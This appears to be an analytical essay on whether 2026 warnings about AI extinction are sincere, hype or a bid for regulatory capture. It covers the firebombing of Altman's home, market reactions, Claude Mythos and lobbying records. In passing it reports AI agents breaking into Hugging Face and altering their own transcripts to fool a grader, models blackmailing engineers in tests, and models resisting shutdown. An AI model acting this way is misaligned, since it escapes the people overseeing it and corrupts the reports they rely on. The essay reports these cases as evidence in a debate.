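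The basis for a prediction seems to be a better guide to whether it is true than how the story ends. By that standard, warnings about AI have more in common with the physicists' than with Miller's, because many come from people who build the technology and can point to experiments. But nobody can calculate what a superintelligent AI would do the way nuclear physicists could calculate how much energy a bomb would release. The comparison with nuclear weapons therefore supports taking the danger seriously much better than it supports Yudkowsky's near certainty.

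In another reply, a forum user found it much easier to think of cases where technologically stronger strangers caused disaster than cases where anyone brought heaven on earth. That is a good reason to treat the catastrophe and the paradise in the messianic story separately. Failed prophecies count against the promised paradise at least as much as against the catastrophe, and accelerationists are usually the ones promising paradise.

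AI risk may also resemble apocalyptic religion partly because of how people tell the story. One reader suspected that people were forcing AI risk into a familiar Christian plot, in which a single godlike being arrives and decides everyone's fate. If so, they may be neglecting less dramatic possibilities, such as an economy that gradually stops needing people. This seems the most useful point in the religious comparison, because it is a reason to distrust one part of the story without dismissing the whole danger.

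A weaker defense appeals to the quality of the community's thinking. People who have seen many convincing arguments proved wrong learn to ignore such arguments, which is often sensible. One effective altruist replied that people working on AI risk reason more carefully than most groups that expect the world to end, and that they invite criticism. But believers in most failed prophecies presumably trusted their own reasoning too. An outsider would need to see independent tests of the claims, and the alignment papers in Navaie's small sample cited none.

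Premise 2 has another problem when the prediction is human extinction. If someone had ever predicted it correctly, nobody would have survived to record it. People who look back will therefore always find that past predictions of extinction failed, whether extinction was very unlikely or their ancestors were lucky.

This point removes some evidence against extinction but adds none for it, and it applies equally to the silliest prediction of extinction. It also doesn't help predictions of events that would leave witnesses. Miller's followers could see that Christ had not returned, and plagues that killed a third of a population left plenty of people to describe them. A better objection to premise 2 is that a long record of survival is weak evidence about a new technology, such as a machine that can outwit its makers, which nobody could have built in 1844.

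### The attack on Sam Altman's home

Apocalyptic language could do harm even if the warnings are true. People began seriously debating this after someone attacked the San Francisco home of OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, on April 10, 2026.

*Texas Man Faces Multiple Federal Charges Related To Attack On AI Company* (2026), from the U.S. Attorney's Office for the Northern District of California, summarizes a federal complaint accusing Daniel Moreno-Gama, 20, of traveling from Texas to kill Altman. He allegedly threw a Molotov cocktail at Altman's house at about 4 a.m. and set a gate on fire, according to OPB's *Man accused in Molotov cocktail attack of OpenAI CEO's home* (2026). Less than an hour later, he allegedly struck the glass doors of OpenAI's headquarters with a chair and said he had come to burn the place down and kill anyone inside. Nobody was hurt. Police found kerosene and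 a document, "Your Last Warning", that called for killing AI executives and investors and listed names and addresses. It ended with a letter telling Altman that if he lived, he should take it as "a sign from the divine".

Moreno-Gama pleaded not guilty to attempted murder and also faces federal charges. His lawyer said in July that he had been suffering from acute psychosis, according to ABC7 San Francisco's *Man accused of throwing Molotov cocktail at OpenAI CEO's SF home* (2026). Maxwell (2026), in *Police Search For Potential Co-Conspirator In OpenAI Firebomb Attack*, reported that police were looking for a possible accomplice, a young woman who had phoned his hotel to request a late checkout.

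His beliefs are unusually well documented, because Longview Investigations had interviewed him for a podcast in January. Its reporters found him on the chat server of the group Stop AI, where he had asked whether talking about violence would get him banned. He told one of them he was interested in "Luigi-ing some tech CEOs", a reference to Luigi Mangione, whom prosecutors accuse of murdering a health insurance executive. He said the arguments of Yudkowsky, Max Tegmark and others had drawn him in, and that their opponents mostly had no good answers. He had come to think that artificial general intelligence would probably end the human race. But when the interviewer asked whether someone should kill Altman, he said no, because one person wouldn't make much difference.

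The warnings therefore influenced what Moreno-Gama feared. It is much harder to say how far they caused the attack, since many people have heard the same arguments without attacking anyone. His mental health may have been important, although the interviewer found him earnest and cogent in January.

### The dispute over rhetoric

Some supporters of the AI industry blamed the people giving the warnings. Sriram Krishnan, a White House adviser, said "doomers" should look seriously at what they had "helped incite", according to The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026). *From AI Doomerism to Molotov Cocktail*, from the investor Garry Tan's Garry's List, called such attacks the "predictable endpoint" of an ideology and said that Moreno-Gama held six community roles in PauseAI.

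PauseAI's *Statement on the attack on Sam Altman's residence* (2026) says the suspect had no role in the organization. He had posted 34 messages on its public server in about two years. None explicitly called for violence, and moderators had warned him over one ambiguous message. Both accounts could be literally accurate, because "roles" on a chat server are often just tags beside a user's name. Goldman's *Pause AI and Stop AI* (2026) reports that Stop AI also condemned the attack and said he had never been a member.

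It is plausible that apocalyptic rhetoric makes violence more likely, though calling the violence "predictable" is too strong. Abrams (2026), in *Less Apocalyptic Rhetoric Can Help Mitigate Anti-Tech Violence*, argues that people who think the end is near tolerate more risk and become more willing to support extreme acts. Her examples are the Islamic State, white supremacists who want to hasten society's collapse, and the Zizians. She wants AI leaders to be open about the risks but to speak from facts rather than fear.

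Even by her own figures, the link between apocalyptic belief and violence is weak for any one believer. She cites a 2022 poll in which nearly 40% of Americans thought they were living in the end times, and almost none of them have attacked anyone. A rare effect can still matter when the audience is enormous, but measuring it would require comparing people who heard the warnings with similar people who didn't. Attacks over AI also have motives other than fear of extinction. A few days before the attack on Altman's home, someone fired 13 rounds at the home of an Indianapolis councilor who had supported a data center, and left a note that read "no data centers".

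It is also unclear which statements Abrams would have people drop. Her examples of apocalyptic rhetoric include Altman's testimony that if AI goes wrong, "it can go quite wrong", a warning that is hard to soften without hiding the risk.

Altman wrote after the attack that fear about AI was justified, and asked people to "de-escalate the rhetoric". Platformer's *Sam Altman's second thoughts*, by a columnist whose fiancé works at Anthropic, responded that he and other AI executives had talked this way for a decade. In 2015 Altman called superhuman machine intelligence probably the greatest threat to humanity's continued existence. He is therefore poorly placed to ask for calm, though he could be inconsistent and still be right that inflammatory language is dangerous.

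Yudkowsky answered the critics in *Only Law Can Prevent Extinction*. He argues that a danger can be real even if someone might use it to justify violence. He also argues that violence wouldn't work, since other people would replace a dead executive and other companies would buy a ruined company's chips. In his view, only a ban that governments enforce everywhere could stop superintelligence. He compares this to the years after 1945, when people who feared nuclear war built an international system to limit the spread of weapons rather than attacking the owners of uranium mines.

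This convincingly answers critics who say that anyone who sincerely believed the warnings would turn to violence, but it is less reassuring as a way to prevent attacks. Moreno-Gama had said in January that killing one person would achieve little, and prosecutors say he tried anyway, with a document asking others to join him.

Zvi Mowshowitz shares much of Yudkowsky's concern, but in *Political Violence Is Never Acceptable* he tells some people on his own side to stop calling AI developers murderers or evil, and to stop saying that the companies brought violence on themselves. He would keep plain statements of cause and effect, including "if anyone builds it, everyone dies" from those who believe it, and estimates of p(doom). He objects to demands that people stop talking about extinction altogether, because those who make them ignore whether the danger is real.

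Mowshowitz's rule is sensible, because listeners can evaluate a probability, while the word "murderer" mainly gives them someone to hate. The rule can't remove the risk of violence entirely, since Moreno-Gama said he was moved by arguments as well as by fear. Whether the remaining risk is worth taking depends on how likely the catastrophe is and whether public warnings help to prevent it. If the chance of catastrophe is close to zero, even a small risk of violence is hard to justify, but if it is 10%, keeping quiet could lead to far more deaths.

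PauseAI argues that peaceful campaigns make violence less likely, because frightened people would otherwise act alone, with nobody urging restraint. Moreno-Gama spent about two years on its server, which evidently did not restrain him, but nobody can count the people whom a protest or petition kept from violence.

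## Whether warnings of danger are hype

Some critics think that warnings about AI advertise the companies that build it, even if the people giving the warnings don't intend this. They often call this "criti-hype", a word that Lee Vinsel, who studies science and technology at Virginia Tech, coined in a 2021 essay for criticism that "both feeds and feeds on hype". In his explanation, quoted in the blog post *Criti-hype, a term I find both absurd and ugly-cute, like a pug*, start-ups and their publicists announce that self-driving cars or genetic engineering will soon transform society, and some critics of the technology believe them but say the change will be terrible instead of wonderful. Vinsel complained that academics did this too, and won significant grants for it.

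He was writing about outsiders who repeat companies' claims. Vice applied his word to AI doom in a podcast. Richard Seymour, in Jacobin's *AI Doomsaying Is an Aggressive Sales Pitch* (2026), applied it to Jacob Coxon, who had just left Anthropic, and Evan Hubinger, who still worked there. This stretches the term, because people who build a model can test it themselves instead of relying on a press release. They may still overestimate it, but for other reasons.

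"Hype" implies exaggeration. *Deflating “Hype” Won’t Save Us* defines AI hype as a promise that a tool can do something, or soon will, when it can't or won't. By that definition, a true warning isn't hype, even if someone profits from it. A company that sells storm shutters profits from hurricane warnings, but those warnings are hype only if they exaggerate the danger.

Seymour therefore has to show that the warnings are exaggerated. He argues that a large language model, like a thermostat, has no goals of its own. Researchers may describe a model as having a goal when this helps them predict its behavior. In his view, they go wrong when they treat the goal as a real cause of that behavior and reason that a model with one bad goal will acquire others, such as avoiding being switched off.

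This is a fair warning about language, but the danger depends on what a system does. A chess program can beat its opponents without having an inner life. Similarly, if an AI agent reliably removes obstacles to its task, a person who tries to switch it off is in danger even if the agent has no real goals.

Seymour also discusses the July attack on Hugging Face. According to *Il panico fa crescere i guadagni* (2026), Internazionale's summary of his article, he says OpenAI's testers had given the agents tools and loosened their safeguards, so the agents only did what people had set them up to do. People did make those decisions, but The American Conservative's *Dario Amodei’s AI Cartel*, which is also critical of the AI companies, reports that the agents also altered transcripts of their own activity to trick an automated grader. Nobody had set them up to do that, or to break into another company.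 The incident was far from an extinction event, but it makes loss of control hard to dismiss as pure exaggeration.

He also counts OpenAI's solution of the Navier–Stokes problem as hype because, he says, the company built on two mathematicians' results and nobody had peer-reviewed the proof. But a computer has checked the proof, so the dispute is about credit, not whether the result is right.

### Four claims in one accusation

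People who call the warnings hype may be making any of four claims:

- Warnings make AI look more powerful.
- Looking powerful brings AI companies customers or investors.
- Companies give the warnings in order to attract customers or investors.
- Companies give the warnings in order to get regulation that shuts out competitors.

The claims about effects don't require anyone to be dishonest, so proof that a chief executive is sincere would not answer them. Seymour says he doesn't doubt that Coxon and Hubinger speak in good faith. Serazio (2026), in *AI might “kill us all.” That’s still a savvy sales pitch*, calls the warnings part of the sales pitch, "intentional or not". The science writer Philip Ball, in Prospect, thinks the industry has promoted a myth about its own genius so successfully that it now seems to believe the myth itself.

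Defector's *What If We Could Have A Future?* offers another version, in which the alarm is meant to make AI seem inevitable. It argues that people inside the industry want the public to stop asking whether anyone should build such systems and start asking how, and that they overwhelmingly don't want development to slow down. The heads of Anthropic and OpenAI asked for a slowdown that same month, which counts against this, although neither company stopped training models at the time. Gil Luria, an analyst at the investment firm D.A. Davidson, said that until they announced a moratorium, "they're not actually slowing down".

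### Whether fear sells

The charge of hype rests on the idea that danger is a sign of ability. Techdirt's *The AI Doomers' Playbook* quotes the journalist Brian Merchant, who argued that OpenAI needn't worry about scaring off customers because it sells fearsome power. Serazio, a professor of communication at Boston College, jokes that an AI that can wipe out civilization can surely handle some of your work emails.

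The first step has some experimental support. In Hoes and Gilardi's experiments, headlines about existential risk made people rate AI as more capable of causing existential harm. But nobody asked them whether they would buy a subscription, and a person can think a product is powerful and still not want to use it.

In *AI has the worst sales pitch I've ever seen*, the economics writer Noah Smith (2026) imagines a salesman for a "Cursed Microwave" that cooks food perfectly, paralyzes the whole family and has a 2 to 25% chance of doing something much worse. *Dear AI Companies*, on Cal Newport's website, similarly compares AI companies to Ford announcing that its pickup trucks may soon burst into flames and that it can't do anything about this while less cautious car companies exist.

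These comparisons miss part of Merchant's point. A badly made truck can catch fire, but an AI system would have to be very good at planning and hacking to take over the world, and businesses would pay for those skills. Fear could therefore attract investors or corporate buyers even as it repels the public.

Companies' advertisements suggest that they don't expect fear to sell to consumers. Serazio studied more than seventy recent AI commercials and names entrepreneurial empowerment and efficiency as their themes. The ads show AI organizing book clubs and writing children's fan letters. This counts against his argument, since companies have the most control over their pitch in paid advertising.

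Seymour describes a subtler benefit. If a dangerous technology is coming anyway, a company can say that conscientious people should build it before reckless ones do. Fear then justifies the company's existence and its need for money. Something like this happened at Anthropic. Its main early investors had ties to effective altruism or the rationalists, and presumably wouldn't have chosen Anthropic if it had shown no interest in the danger. So warnings probably helped bring in early investment, but from people who already shared the fear.

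### What investors did in September and November 2026

Dario Amodei published "We Must Pace the Frontier" on Saturday, September 12, and markets next opened on Monday. The Straits Times' *Global AI stocks tumble as industry’s biggest names sound the alarm* records a 6% fall in an index of American chip companies. SoftBank, a large investor in OpenAI, fell as much as 13.2%. OpenAI's Sam Altman also said his company would not sell shares to the public in 2026, citing safety.

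This looks bad for the theory that fear sells, but some large AI companies gained. The Fortune reporter Eva Roytburg (2026), in *Wall Street’s AI doomsday trade is here*, found Alphabet up almost 2% and Microsoft up 1.6% that morning. Luria explained to her that chipmakers need their customers to keep building data centers. If progress slowed, Microsoft and Google could stop building and collect the returns on what they already had. (Accounts of Meta differ. Roytburg has it rising by roughly 1.4%, and The Straits Times has it falling by slightly more than that.)

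There was other bad news too, as oil had risen above $108 a barrel and the yield on ten-year US government bonds had touched 5%. Some chip stocks recovered during the day, according to International Business Times' *Nvidia Shares Slide 3.15%*.

Even without those complications, the fall would be a poor test, because Amodei's essay combined a warning with a request to slow down. A slowdown means fewer chip orders whether or not AI is dangerous. Coxon's resignation thread a few days earlier would be a better case, since it contained a stark warning and came from someone with no power to bring about a slowdown. An economist could compare AI companies' shares with the rest of the market in the hours after the thread spread.

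Anthropic went public on November 19. The Algorithmic Bridge's *Wall Street Is Wrong About Anthropic* reports a price of $83 a share, which valued the company at $1.5 trillion, and asks whether investors valued it so highly despite the risks or because of them. The New Republic's *Is the Anthropic IPO Really the Last Act of a Desperate Class?* says the shares rose more than 34% before falling back, and The Business Times' *The end might be nigh. Here, have some Anthropic shares* (2026) puts the day's gain at 17%.

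The warnings didn't prevent a successful sale, but Anthropic's finances are a simpler explanation for the demand. Its second-quarter revenue was over $11.5 billion, and it reportedly made a profit for the second quarter running, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Talk of AI pause slams Nvidia, AMD and Intel* (2026). Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, evidently didn't have to fear AI to want to invest in it. In September, he was calling the doomsday scenarios totally unfounded while Nvidia was reportedly discussing an investment of up to $10 billion in Anthropic.

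Fear may also have encouraged some buyers. In Channel 4 News' *‘Godfather’ of artificial intelligence warns an AI ‘Chernobyl’ is coming*, the investor Paul Kedrosky compared the rush to "the last plane out of Saigon", a last chance to make money before something worse happened. He was partly joking, and one investor's impression can't show how common the feeling was.

### GPT-2

In February 2019, OpenAI announced GPT-2, a language model that could write passable paragraphs on almost any subject. The company worried that people would use it for fake news, impersonation and spam, so it released a small version and held back the largest, which had 1.5 billion parameters (the numbers a model learns in training). OpenAI called this an experiment and said it wasn't sure the decision was right. Most headlines left out that doubt and described an AI too dangerous to release.

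Critics accused OpenAI of seeking publicity and of preventing other researchers from checking its work. In *Too dangerous to release, too valuable to question*, Mafinyani (2026) treats the episode as the start of a pattern and blames Jack Clark, who worked on policy at OpenAI and later co-founded Anthropic.

OpenAI released larger versions over the next nine months. In August, two young researchers from Brown University built their own copy with about $50,000 worth of computing. OpenAI released the full model in November, saying it had seen no strong evidence of misuse.

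OpenAI's fear about GPT-2 was wrong, or at least premature. People have since used much better models for some of the purposes the company worried about. Anthropic reported in September 2026 that people had used Claude for fraud, surveillance and hacking.

There is also evidence that the worry was sincere. *AI Safety Is Not A Corporate Plot* (Alexander, 2026) describes Amodei, who was then at OpenAI, as anxious to the point of paranoia and constantly insisting to colleagues that their work was too dangerous to release. The warning may still have helped OpenAI commercially. Microsoft invested $1 billion in the company five months after the announcement, though GPT-2 was an impressive model and might have attracted the money without any warning.

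### Claude Mythos

On April 7, 2026, Anthropic announced Claude Mythos, a model it considered too dangerous for general release, and gave access only to selected organizations. It said the model had found thousands of "zero-day" vulnerabilities (flaws that a program's makers don't know about) across every major operating system and web browser. Three days later, the US treasury secretary and the chair of the Federal Reserve held an emergency meeting with the heads of large banks.

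Mafinyani collects the main objections:

- Officials relied on Anthropic's word. A week after the meeting, the Treasury's own chief information officer was still trying to get access to the model.
- The *Financial Times* reported, citing several people with direct knowledge, that Anthropic withheld Mythos because it lacked the computing power to offer it widely.
- The security company Aisle ran the flaws that Anthropic had showcased through eight open models. All eight detected the most prominent one, including a small model that costs 11 cents per million tokens (fragments of text).
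- Anthropic's value rose from $380 billion in February to more than $1 trillion about ten weeks later, with no new product on sale.

Officials' reliance on an announcement is a good reason for governments to have their own testers, but it is not evidence that the announcement was true or false.

The report about computing power is the most damaging to Anthropic. Mowshowitz (2026) reports in *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* that Amodei has cited the delay of Mythos as a costly choice the company made for safety. If Anthropic couldn't have served the model to everyone anyway, the delay cost it much less than it appeared to. Anthropic may have delayed the model both for safety and because it lacked computing power. A company short of computing power still has to decide who gets the model first, and it could have sold access to the highest bidder.

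Aisle's test is weaker than it sounds because the small models examined flaws that Mythos had already found. Recognizing a bug in the right piece of code is much easier than finding it in an entire operating system. A model that also flags harmless code would waste its users' time. A fairer test would give Mythos and its cheaper competitors the same unfamiliar software and count the real flaws and false alarms each one reports.

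The rise in value has other possible causes. The February figure came from a funding round and the later one from trades in existing shares, so the two aren't strictly comparable. Mafinyani says Anthropic hit no revenue milestone, but its revenue was growing very fast.

Later events support the general warning better than the claim that Mythos was special. By July, agents running an unreleased OpenAI model had broken into Hugging Face. So AI that could attack real companies did exist, and Anthropic wasn't the only company with it.

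Mafinyani sees Mythos as the latest of four false alarms. Another was a 2025 report that Claude Opus 4 blackmailed fictional engineers in 84% of tests. Mafinyani concludes that the prompts were responsible, because Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash did the same in 96% of tests and OpenAI's GPT-4.1 in 80%. But if three companies' models all do it, the hazard is more widespread. Another alarm was Amodei's forecast that AI could push unemployment to 20% within one to five years, but a year without a spike can't refute that.

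### Regulatory capture

In his 2023 essay, Marc Andreessen used the economist Bruce Yandle's phrase "Baptists and bootleggers" to describe how AI regulation could fall to regulatory capture, meaning that it would serve the firms it is supposed to restrain. Baptists supported bans on alcohol because they thought drinking was wrong, while bootleggers supported the bans because they sold more when legal shops closed. Andreessen cast people who sincerely fear AI as the Baptists. The bootleggers were AI executives who would make more money if the government protected a cartel of approved companies from start-ups and open-source software. He thought the bootleggers usually get the law they want.

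In October 2025 David Sacks, then the White House's AI adviser, accused Anthropic of using fear to carry out a sophisticated strategy of regulatory capture, and blamed it for a wave of state laws. His comments followed an essay by Jack Clark about Clark's own fear of AI. Amodei replied that harming start-ups would make no sense because they were among Anthropic's most important customers. He also pointed out that SB 53, a California law Anthropic had supported, largely exempts companies with less than $500 million in annual revenue.

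The exemption matters because regulatory capture usually works through fixed costs. Suppose a law costs every AI developer $10 million a year. That is 20% of revenue for a start-up that takes in $50 million, but about 0.02% for Anthropic at its mid-2026 revenue rate. A company that wanted to drive out start-ups would ask for a law without an exemption.

The two companies' records on legislation also differ:

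| Proposal | Anthropic | OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| SB 1047, California's 2024 bill on catastrophic risk | Asked for changes, then said the benefits probably outweighed the costs | Opposed it |
| A ten-year ban on state AI laws, which the US Senate rejected in 2025 | Opposed the ban | Had asked for federal relief from state laws |
| SB 53, California's 2025 law on the most advanced models | Endorsed it | Asked the state to accept compliance with federal or European arrangements instead |

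OpenAI has resisted rules as an ordinary company would, which is hard to reconcile with a plan to use fear to obtain them. The regulatory capture theory therefore depends on Anthropic's record, and SB 53 fits the theory badly.

A bill that Anthropic drafted, which leaked in October 2026, is better evidence of self-interest. It would have overridden so many state laws that Zvi Mowshowitz, who wants strict regulation, did not think it was clearly better than passing nothing. Anthony Cimino, who leads Anthropic's work with the federal government, replied that the draft put the company's published proposals into legislative language for a few congressional offices and left out some of what the company would eventually like (Mowshowitz 2026, *Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling*). Overriding state laws would make life easier for Anthropic's competitors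 as well as Anthropic, so the draft was ordinary lobbying for lighter rules and would not have shut anyone out.

Amodei's proposals of November 30 went further. They include risk assessments before training, mandatory testing by government agencies or organizations that they license, and government power to block a model even from internal use, according to HotAir's *Anthropic's Dario Amodei* (2026). HotAir objects that Anthropic and its friends directly control the likely testers. The American Conservative makes a more careful version of this objection, noting that the evaluator METR gets some of its funding from Open Philanthropy, which Holden Karnofsky, now at Anthropic, co-founded. Anthropic has also hired the consulting firm Accenture as an evaluator, for $1 billion over five years.

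HotAir's version goes too far, because sharing a donor with someone doesn't put you under their control. The conflicts of interest are still worth regulating. Accenture's conflict has nothing to do with effective altruism and may be the larger problem, because an examiner is reluctant to fail a client who pays it $200 million a year. A law could have the government choose the examiners and pay them from a fee on all developers.

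Critics also disagree about whom a slowdown would help. The American Conservative expects a cartel of established companies. The technology analyst Dan Ives told investors that if OpenAI and Anthropic slowed down, Meta and others could use the time to catch up. Either could happen, depending on the rule. A limit on how fast the leaders may advance helps the companies behind them, while a costly license that every developer needs hurts the smallest. A strict safety law might also rule out open models, even if nobody wrote it for that purpose, because a developer who has published a model can't monitor what people do with it or take it back.

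People can worry about regulatory capture and still support regulation. In *There’s a Right Way to Regulate AI—and a Very Wrong Way*, Noah (2026) calls Trump a fool for saying that AI needs no regulation, and also warns against letting Anthropic and OpenAI decide the solution.

### Scott Alexander's rebuttal

In an October 2026 essay, Alexander tries to refute the claims that companies talk about extinction to hype their products, to distract from present harms or to capture regulators. He calls all three claims clearly false and gives three reasons.

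Alexander argues that experts outside the companies are just as worried. His main evidence is a 2024 survey by Katja Grace and colleagues of 1,580 researchers who had presented papers at large AI conferences. He says most were academics with no company affiliation. More than half gave at least a 10% chance that AI would cause "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species", and 72% wanted AI safety research to get more priority.

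The wording matters because someone who expects people to lose power but survive would count toward the 10%. The response rate matters too. About 15% of the people invited to the group's previous survey replied. At that rate, if half of those who replied gave at least 10%, the share among everyone invited could range from 7.5%, if no nonrespondents agreed, to 92.5%, if all of them did. Neither extreme is likely, but researchers who worry about AI may well be more willing to answer questions about it.

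Even the low figure would mean that many people with nothing to sell take the danger seriously, which is enough to refute the idea that companies invented the danger. To show that outsiders are "just as" worried, Alexander would also need to compare academics' answers with those of company employees.

Alexander also lists people who gave up money to speak. When Daniel Kokotajlo left OpenAI in 2024, he refused to sign an agreement not to criticize the company, even though refusing could have cost him $2 million in shares. Someone exaggerating the danger to raise the value of those shares would not have risked them. Alexander overreaches slightly when he counts Hinton among those without ties to a major AI company, since Hinton had only just left Google.

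None of this answers Vinsel, because criti-hype can occur without the corporate plot that Alexander refutes. Vinsel's original targets included academics, who can also gain attention and grants from a frightening technology and can get an exaggerated picture of it from companies.

**Company leaders warned of danger before they had companies.** On October 27, 2013, when Amodei didn't work in technology, he discussed how to reduce the danger from superintelligence with Yudkowsky and others, in a conversation whose record runs to 62 pages. In 2017, as an OpenAI employee, he told the *80,000 Hours* podcast that he hoped AI developers could cooperate, because he feared an arms race in which they would neglect safety. Sam Altman warned about superhuman machine intelligence in 2015, months before OpenAI was founded.

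This is Alexander's best argument. People who warned of danger in 2013 could not have been trying to raise the share price of a company that didn't exist yet. This explains where the belief came from, but not why people emphasize it now. An executive may sincerely hold many beliefs and repeat only those that are good for business. Investors may also have favored founders with dramatic beliefs over equally able founders without them. If so, the warnings would help to sell AI even though nobody adopted the beliefs for that reason.

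**The plots would be bad business.** Alexander thinks they would be "incredibly dumb". The fall in share prices after Amodei's essay and Altman's decision to postpone selling shares are consistent with this. So is Anthropic's warning to investors in its prospectus that a serious accident with any company's AI could bring a public backlash and sweeping regulation that hurt Anthropic too, according to Boston 25 News' *Risks spelled out for Anthropic investors include blowback from runaway AI*.

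But a strategy that is bad for an industry can be good for one company in it. If customers are nervous, the company that talks most about safety may win their business. Companies also make mistakes, so the fact that a plan is foolish is only moderate evidence that nobody has tried it. And Anthropic's value roughly quadrupled between February and November 2026, while it was giving these warnings. That makes it hard to defend calling the strategy "incredibly dumb", though it doesn't show that the warnings helped.

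### Telling the explanations apart

A company can have several motives at once, but they lead to different predictions:

| If companies warn mainly because... | They should... |
|---|---|
| they think AI is dangerous | warn investors as plainly as the public, and accept limits that cost them money |
| fear sells | give investors and customers the starkest warnings, and stop if sales suffer |
| they want rules that exclude competitors | favor fixed costs without exemptions, and oppose limits that mostly bind the leaders |

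Anthropic's prospectus lets readers compare what the company tells investors with what it tells everyone else. CBS News' *Anthropic's IPO filing lists 93 pages of risks* quotes the prospectus's warnings about "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity" and about models that might resist shutdown or resort to blackmail. Mills (2026), in *Anthropic's IPO outlines AI's extraordinary risks*, reports that the risk section has 69,800 words, compared with 15,600 in Meta's.

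The length of the risk section in Anthropic's S-1 is weak evidence of whether the company's warnings are a sales pitch, because companies list risks partly so that investors can't sue them later for hiding something. The filing's emphasis is more informative. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, found that the filing mentions existential risk only briefly, treats alignment mostly as an ordinary business problem and is written to make Anthropic sound like a normal company. He expects catastrophe unless a great deal changes, so he would find most prospectuses too calm. Still, if Anthropic thought that fear of extinction attracted investors, it had reason to emphasize that risk in the filing. Softening the message for investors reflects badly on the company's candor, but it is also evidence against the theory that the message is a sales pitch.

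Internal records would be the best evidence of motive, as they were for tobacco companies. A little is already public about OpenAI. In 2017 Amodei hired a lawyer, Page Hedley, who showed executives a plan for avoiding a catastrophic arms race through a coalition of AI developers. Hedley told the *New Yorker* that OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, kept asking how this would help the company raise money and win. If the warnings had been a fundraising scheme, Brockman should have already understood how they would help.

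Actions that hurt a company are also informative, but only if they have no obvious commercial benefit. Amodei lists Anthropic's support for limits on exporting advanced chips among the choices that hurt it. That support angered Nvidia and the White House, but the limits also handicap Chinese competitors. He has complained that people can always suggest an ulterior motive, and in this case they have a plausible one. In November he announced a delay of at least six weeks to Anthropic's next model, which is a clearer example, though a short delay does little harm to a leading company.

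The speed limit he proposes for recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build better AI systems, would be a much larger sacrifice. Mowshowitz reads Anthropic's prospectus as saying that such self-improvement is the core of its business plan and that the company will lose to its rivals without it. The limit wasn't in the bill that Anthropic showed to Congress, and Cimino said the company was still working out whether it could turn the ideas about pacing into legislation. If a bill with a strict limit comes to a vote, Anthropic's lobbying on it will be better evidence of its motives than another essay.
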